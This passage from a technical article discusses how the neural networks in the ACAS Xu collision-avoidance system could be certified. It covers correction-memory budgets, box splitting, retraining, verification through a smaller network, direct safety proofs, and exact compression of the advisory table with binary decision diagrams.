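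HCAS and VCAS are also much smaller than the real systems. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system. With 40 parts, that is 48 billion points. A correction with five inputs would take 21 bytes, so 512 MB would hold about 24 million corrections. The networks could therefore be wrong at no more than 0.05% of the points. The HCAS networks were wrong at 0.35%, and at that rate the corrections would take 3.5 GB.

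The threshold here is very high, about 99.95%, but completeness can't decide whether the component can be used, because every point has a definite answer and so i and c are equal. That depends instead on how accurate the networks are and how compactly the software stores their mistakes.

### Other ways past the threshold

An applicant whose verifier proves too little can split the undecided boxes, as branch-and-bound does. The MathWorks guide checks the ACAS Xu networks with an adaptive mesh of this kind. For a safety net, splitting a box saves memory only if the verifier then proves every piece. If one piece stays unproved, the software still has to store one box, and if two stay unproved, storing the original takes less memory. Splitting is more useful when the concern is how often the fallback has to act, since each proved piece reduces that slightly.

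Retraining the networks in the 2021 hybrid greatly reduced the number of boxes in which they failed, from about 40,600 to at most 6,750. The retraining aimed directly at accuracy, whereas certified training for image classifiers reduces it. Damour and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the whole table and encouraged them to memorise it.

Average accuracy can hide where a network fails. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the table, the networks matched it at 92% to 99% of the points where no action was necessary, but at only 57% to 70% of the points where the table calls for a turn. Since most of the table advises no action, engineers who retrain only to raise overall accuracy may improve the network where improvement matters least.

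Christensen and colleagues found that it helps to train networks only to pick the best advisory, rather than to reproduce the scores of all the advisories. Among the smaller VCAS networks, those trained this way made at least ten times fewer mistakes at the median. However, they don't supply the scores that ACAS Xu combines when it faces several aircraft.

Engineers can also verify a smaller network in place of the one they want to use. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) join a large network and a smaller version of it into one network that outputs the difference between them, then bound that difference over the whole region. Suppose the outputs never differ by more than 0.2 and the large network must satisfy y ≤ 1.5. Engineers then need only prove y ≤ 1.3 for the small one, which may take much less time. The method gives up a margin of 0.2,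 so it can fail when the true maximum is close to the limit, and engineers still have to compute a sound bound on the difference.

Narrowing the operating range reduces the number of cases. Damour and colleagues fixed the two speeds, which left 121 times fewer boxes to check. They argued that slower aircraft mostly get similar decisions, so the chosen speeds are usually the worst case. This doesn't prove that the other speeds are safe, so an applicant would have to either limit the aircraft to the chosen speeds or verify the others.

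Proving a different property can also help. The hybrid requires agreement with the table everywhere, even where a different advisory would do no harm. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, who created HCAS and VCAS, tried to prove directly that the aircraft never come too close, which they defined as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

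Their method uses a network verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each region, calculates everywhere the two aircraft could be a second later, and repeats this until the encounter is over. Like bound propagation, this overestimates what can happen, so it can prove the system safe but may be inconclusive.

In this way, they proved both kinds of network safe under stated limits on how the aircraft move. The VCAS networks gave the same advisory as the table only 94.9% of the time, so exact agreement was not necessary for safety. The calculation can also identify regions where the advisory does not affect safety, and engineers could leave those out of the required cases.

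The proof depends on the limits assumed for the aircraft's motion. For the vertical system, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the other aircraft was in level flight, and they relaxed the limits on acceleration and turning until they could no longer prove safety. An operator can keep its own aircraft within such limits but can't control what the other pilot does. Where the proof failed, they could sometimes restore it by changing the controller, for example by making it quicker to alert. Pilots would then get more alerts, some of them unnecessary.

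The last option is to do without a network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the table exactly, using binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. For example, the diagram for "(x and y) or (y and z)" can start with whether y is true. If it isn't, the whole expression is false. If it is, the next question is whether x is true, and z needs checking only if x is false.

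They numbered the grid values of each input and wrote the numbers in binary, which turned every situation into 30 yes-or-no answers. They used a code in which neighbouring values differ in only one digit, so that neighbouring situations, which usually have the same advisory, could share more of the diagram. The diagram's size also depended on the order of the questions. For one part of the table, a better order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

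| | Size of each of the five parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 4.7 GB |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | about 2.4 MB |
| Decision diagrams | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | 11.9 MB |

Keeping only the winning advisory, not the scores, gives a tenfold saving, and the diagrams give roughly another factor of 40. Boniol and colleagues compared the final program with every entry of the table and found no differences. On an ordinary desktop computer, the program took an average of 0.45 millionths of a second per decision, compared with 1.6 for the networks. The program can also settle definitely whether the table has a given property, and it provides a counterexample if the property fails.

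For an encounter with one other aircraft, the diagrams remove the main reason for using a network, and so the need to decide which verifier to buy. They can't yet replace the networks when there are several aircraft, because they leave out the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger.
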